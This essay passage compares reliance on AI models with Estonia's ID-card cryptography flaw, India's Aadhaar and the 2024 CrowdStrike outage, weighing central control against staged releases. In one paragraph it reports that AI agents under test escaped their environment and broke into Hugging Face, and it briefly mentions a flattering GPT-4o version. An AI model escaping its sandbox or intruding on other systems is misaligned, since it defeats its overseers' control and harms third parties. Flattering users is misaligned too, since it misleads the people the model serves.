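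Estonia dealt with the 2017 flaw by moving its ID cards from RSA to elliptic curves, which are now also suspected of being vulnerable. The cards have used 384-bit keys since then, according to the University of Tartu. SK ID Solutions' *Name, Certificate, CRL and OCSP Profile for ID-1 Format Identity Documents* (2022) lists two permitted curves, P-384 and one with longer keys. If Valsorda is right, these cards are in less danger than systems with 256-bit keys, but his reading is still an inference.

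Estonia's police, who issue the country's ID cards, expect to be ready to move to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2030, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia aims to issue quantum-resistant ID cards by 2030* (2026). Liis Valk, who heads the bureau responsible, said that cards already issued remain secure and valid until they expire. It is unclear how much the authorities know about the new weaknesses. Valk said only that international partners regularly warn them about possible future threats.

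If cards last five years and the police stop issuing the old kind in 2030, some people will carry old cards until 2035. If the algorithm were broken, an attacker could impersonate cardholders, as was possible in 2017, and could also read stored copies of files encrypted for their cards. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

A home update like the one in 2017 would be the quickest remedy, but only if the cards' chips can handle it. A signature under ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 96 for a P-384 signature, and a small chip may lack the memory or speed. Some evidence from the United States is encouraging: the General Services Administration has begun running post-quantum encryption on federal employees' cards, as Johnson (2026) reports in *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV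 cards shows new encryption can work*. But the NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. Estonia began issuing a new generation of cards in June 2026 under an eight-year contract with the French company Thales, described in WebWire's *Estonia raises the bar for secure digital identity in Europe*. Whether the new cards' chips can take a post-quantum update may matter more than the 2030 date.

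Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. The companies have an easier job because they can mostly update software on their own machines, while Estonia may have to give every cardholder a new chip. Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, said the government would discuss how much extra money a faster change would need.

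## Is a national identity system a fair comparison for AI models?

The comparison is fair for only some failures. An ID card and an AI model can each support thousands of services whose owners can't inspect it, so an outage or a hidden flaw can spread in much the same way. But a model routinely makes mistakes, customers can replace it with a rival's, and it increasingly acts without a person operating it. For a fault that arrives in a remote update, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a closer match than any of the identity failures in Estonia or India.

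### What carries over

Unrelated services can depend on one component without the institutions that run them knowing how much. Early in 2017 Estonian officials asked public institutions how far they relied on the ID card, and only one reported a dependency, which was mild. When the flaw appeared and officials asked what would happen if every card stopped working, all of them had dependencies, according to Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees. Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined whether a service depended on the card if it would run more slowly without it, or only if it would stop. A ministry that asked the same question about AI today would also have to find the models inside software it had bought from contractors.

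Customers cannot inspect the component either. An interviewee said the Estonian side had never seen the card manufacturer's logs, and another said officials realised only in 2013 that the company, not the state, was directing the card's development. AI customers can test a model's answers, but they can't check how the provider trained it.

A country that depends on a foreign AI supplier resembles Estonia more than India, which runs Aadhaar itself. In 2017 Estonia needed Apple's and Google's browsers to work with its repaired cards, and it asked politicians to press the companies. Google got in touch after about a month, while one interviewee recalled that Apple just said "thank you for letting us know". An AI company might respond similarly to a fault that affected only Estonian-language answers, although OpenAI's work with the University of Tartu suggests that a small country can sometimes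 get attention.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk: one model that everybody uses, several models that fail together, models built into large online platforms, and models built into institutions such as the police. The Estonian card is a good guide to the first level, and Aadhaar's role in food rations gives some insight into the last. Neither system is much help with platforms, where a model changes what people see and do and their reactions then change what the model shows them, because an ID card doesn't affect its owner's opinions in this way.

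### Where the comparison breaks down

Faults in AI models are harder to find and clean up than the weak keys in Estonian ID cards. Software could tell from a card's public key whether it was weak, so the state could count the affected cards and notify each owner. A fault in a model usually shows only as a higher error rate, which takes many examples to detect, and no test can sort all the model's past answers into good and bad. However, a model that errs in 2% of cases is still right in the other 98%, whereas anyone who computes a cardholder's secret key can forge that person's signature on anything. Aadhaar is closer to AI because fingerprint matching also fails in some fraction of cases, and people argued for years about how large that fraction was.

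Estonia's government could suspend every affected card in one night, but it could not make people update their cards, and it depended on partners. One interviewee described the card as standing on four "legs", two of them public bodies and two private companies. The provider of a hosted model has more control, because it can replace the model without asking anyone. But no public authority has power over all of a model's users. The US government can order an American company to withdraw a model, as it did in June 2026, but it can't remove every copy that people have downloaded. Estonia's government can't order an American provider to do anything for Estonian hospitals. So a hosted model is quicker to repair than a card, but a country that depends on one has less say over when and how it is repaired.

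A state also has to make sure that each person has only one official identity, whereas an office can use two AI models for the same job. This should make a failing model easier to leave than a failing identity system, but the advantage is limited because Estonians can carry their one digital identity on several devices. Mobile-ID could stand in for the card in 2017 because both identified the person to a website. Two AI models can answer the same question differently, so an office has to test a new model before switching to it.

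The last difference is that a card does nothing until its owner types a code, while AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, can take many steps without anyone approving each one. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that in July 2026 agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This difference makes AI riskier to depend on. If the Estonian certificate service fails, logins stop, but a faulty agent with access to a hospital's records might keep changing them, and a backup would not help until somebody noticed and shut the agent off. An organisation can limit the damage by restricting what its agents may change.

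### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. The company frequently sends the software small files describing new threats. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that told Falcon to examine 21 pieces of data about an event, when the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the 21st from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

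The mismatch had existed since February. In the company's tests and in the first files it sent out, the instruction for the 21st item was a wildcard, meaning "accept anything", so the program never had to look at that item. The software that checked new files before release also assumed there would be 21 items. CrowdStrike had some reason for confidence because four earlier files, sent out in March and April, had worked as expected, but none of them had used the faulty part.

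CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after that were not affected. By then, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the file had affected about 8.5 million devices.

That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they belonged largely to organisations that run critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) notes that 298 of the 500 largest US companies used CrowdStrike, and lists airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services among those hit. A concentration index based on shares of all computers would not have shown this risk, because it would have counted CrowdStrike as a minor supplier.

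Airlines around the world cancelled about 5,000 flights that day. Most US carriers recovered after the weekend, but Delta had cancelled more than 5,500 flights by 22 July and took until the 25th to get back to normal. All the airlines received the same faulty file, so the difference must lie in their own systems and how they restored them.

The best measurements come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of US hospitals' internet-facing systems that the team was already running to detect ransomware attacks. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly supported patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Among hospitals whose networks the team could time, 58% recovered within six hours and 8% took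 more than 48. The scans showed only whether a system responded from outside, so the team couldn't tell whether staff had found a way round the problem or whether any patient was harmed. The sample covered only hospitals that used one company's records software.

### Why a 78-minute mistake took days to repair

CrowdStrike normally repairs its Falcon software over the internet, but Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so an affected machine could crash again before downloading the corrected file. Someone then had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type in a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

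Accounts differ on how much of this work was necessary. Tully and colleagues write that the repair needed direct access to each computer. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, reported that most customers could restart their devices and let the safe file install itself. Both can be partly right. Restarting a machine several times sometimes gave it long enough to fetch the file, but somebody often had to go to the machine to do this. By 21 July Microsoft had released a tool that repaired computers from a USB drive, according to *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July.

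The company says more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never received the bad file, so a smaller share of the crashed machines had probably recovered by each date.

### Which case fits AI best?

| | How a fault shows | Who can stop it spreading | Who has to act in the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian ID card | A test of each key | The state | Each cardholder |
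| Aadhaar | A rate of failed checks | The state | UIDAI, state officials and ration dealers |
| CrowdStrike's file | Computers crash | The company | Often someone at each computer |
| Hosted AI model | A rate of wrong answers, or an outage | The provider | The provider, then each user who needs to retest |

Like an AI provider, CrowdStrike is a private company that can change its product at any hour without help from the thousands of organisations that rely on it, many of them in other countries. Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon, but in July 2024 they had no way to delay the small update files. The outage was so damaging because Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can bring down the whole machine. A model that only drafts letters can't do that to a hospital, but an agent might if it has permission to install software and change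 settings across the hospital's computers.

The comparison fails on repair, because an AI provider's fault is mostly on its own machines. The provider can therefore fix the problem for every customer at once by restoring the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A crashed computer is also easy to notice, while a model can get slightly worse without anyone noticing. Aadhaar's failed fingerprint checks are a better guide to that kind of failure, and the Estonian chips are a better guide to a weakness that attackers might exploit later.

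### Does central control help or cause the crisis?

The Estonian and CrowdStrike cases are both evidence for central control. One decision in Estonia made the weak keys of 760,000 cards useless to attackers, and one at CrowdStrike protected every computer that came online after 05:27. Without someone who can act for everyone, each organisation has to learn of the problem, understand it and respond on its own.

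The opposing argument is that the central channel made the CrowdStrike outage possible. The Congressional Research Service notes that the distribution channels companies built into their products to make updates easier also speed up the harm when an update is bad. Attackers can exploit widely shared software too. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how intruders got into several federal networks in 2019 through SolarWinds Orion, a program that many agencies used to manage their networks.

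The two sides are partly arguing about different powers. A supplier can keep the power to withdraw something quickly, which is useful in a crisis, without changing things everywhere at once, which is how a mistake spreads. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, pausing after each to check for trouble, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

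Falcon's files describe new attacks, so a slower release leaves the last computers to receive them exposed for longer. Releasing in stages is also better at catching crashes than slight falls in quality. For example, OpenAI first tested its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group, and the group liked it.

Fast withdrawal can also do harm if people have nothing to switch to. Estonia's cardholders had an alternative in 2017. Some of Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees thought politicians should always decide on a withdrawal when the economic effects are so large, but a company normally decides whether to withdraw a hosted model. Central control by a company is worth having only if customers can manage without the model for as long as it is withdrawn.

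### What a few famous cases can't tell us

People remember these cases because something went badly wrong. Security companies send out updates every day without crashing anything, and nobody writes a root cause analysis of those updates. Famous failures therefore show that something can happen and how it happens, but they give very little evidence of how often. Estimating that would require a count of all national identity systems, including the ones that never had a serious problem.

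Estonia and India are also unusual countries to learn from. Valtna-Dvořák argues that no other country relies as heavily on a state-issued digital identity as Estonia does. India's system is vast, but the careful measurement of who lost food comes from one state, Jharkhand, which may be better or worse run than other states.

Estonia's success is also hard to interpret because nobody is known to have broken a card. The episode tested how the state handled a warning, but not how it would have handled a forged contract or a disputed election. A single success is also weak evidence, since it would be unsurprising even if repairs of this kind failed half the time.

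People can also easily read a case as proof of what they already believed. GAO concluded from the CrowdStrike outage that agencies should test software and contingency plans, manage their suppliers and share information, which it had been telling them for years. The advice may well be right, but as of September 2024 agencies had still not implemented 528 of the 1,624 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010, so a lack of examples was probably not the main obstacle to adopting them.

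The comparison has the least evidence on the AI side. The outages of 2026 lasted hours, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 before many people relied on it. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a model that thousands of organisations have relied on for years becomes unavailable for a month.
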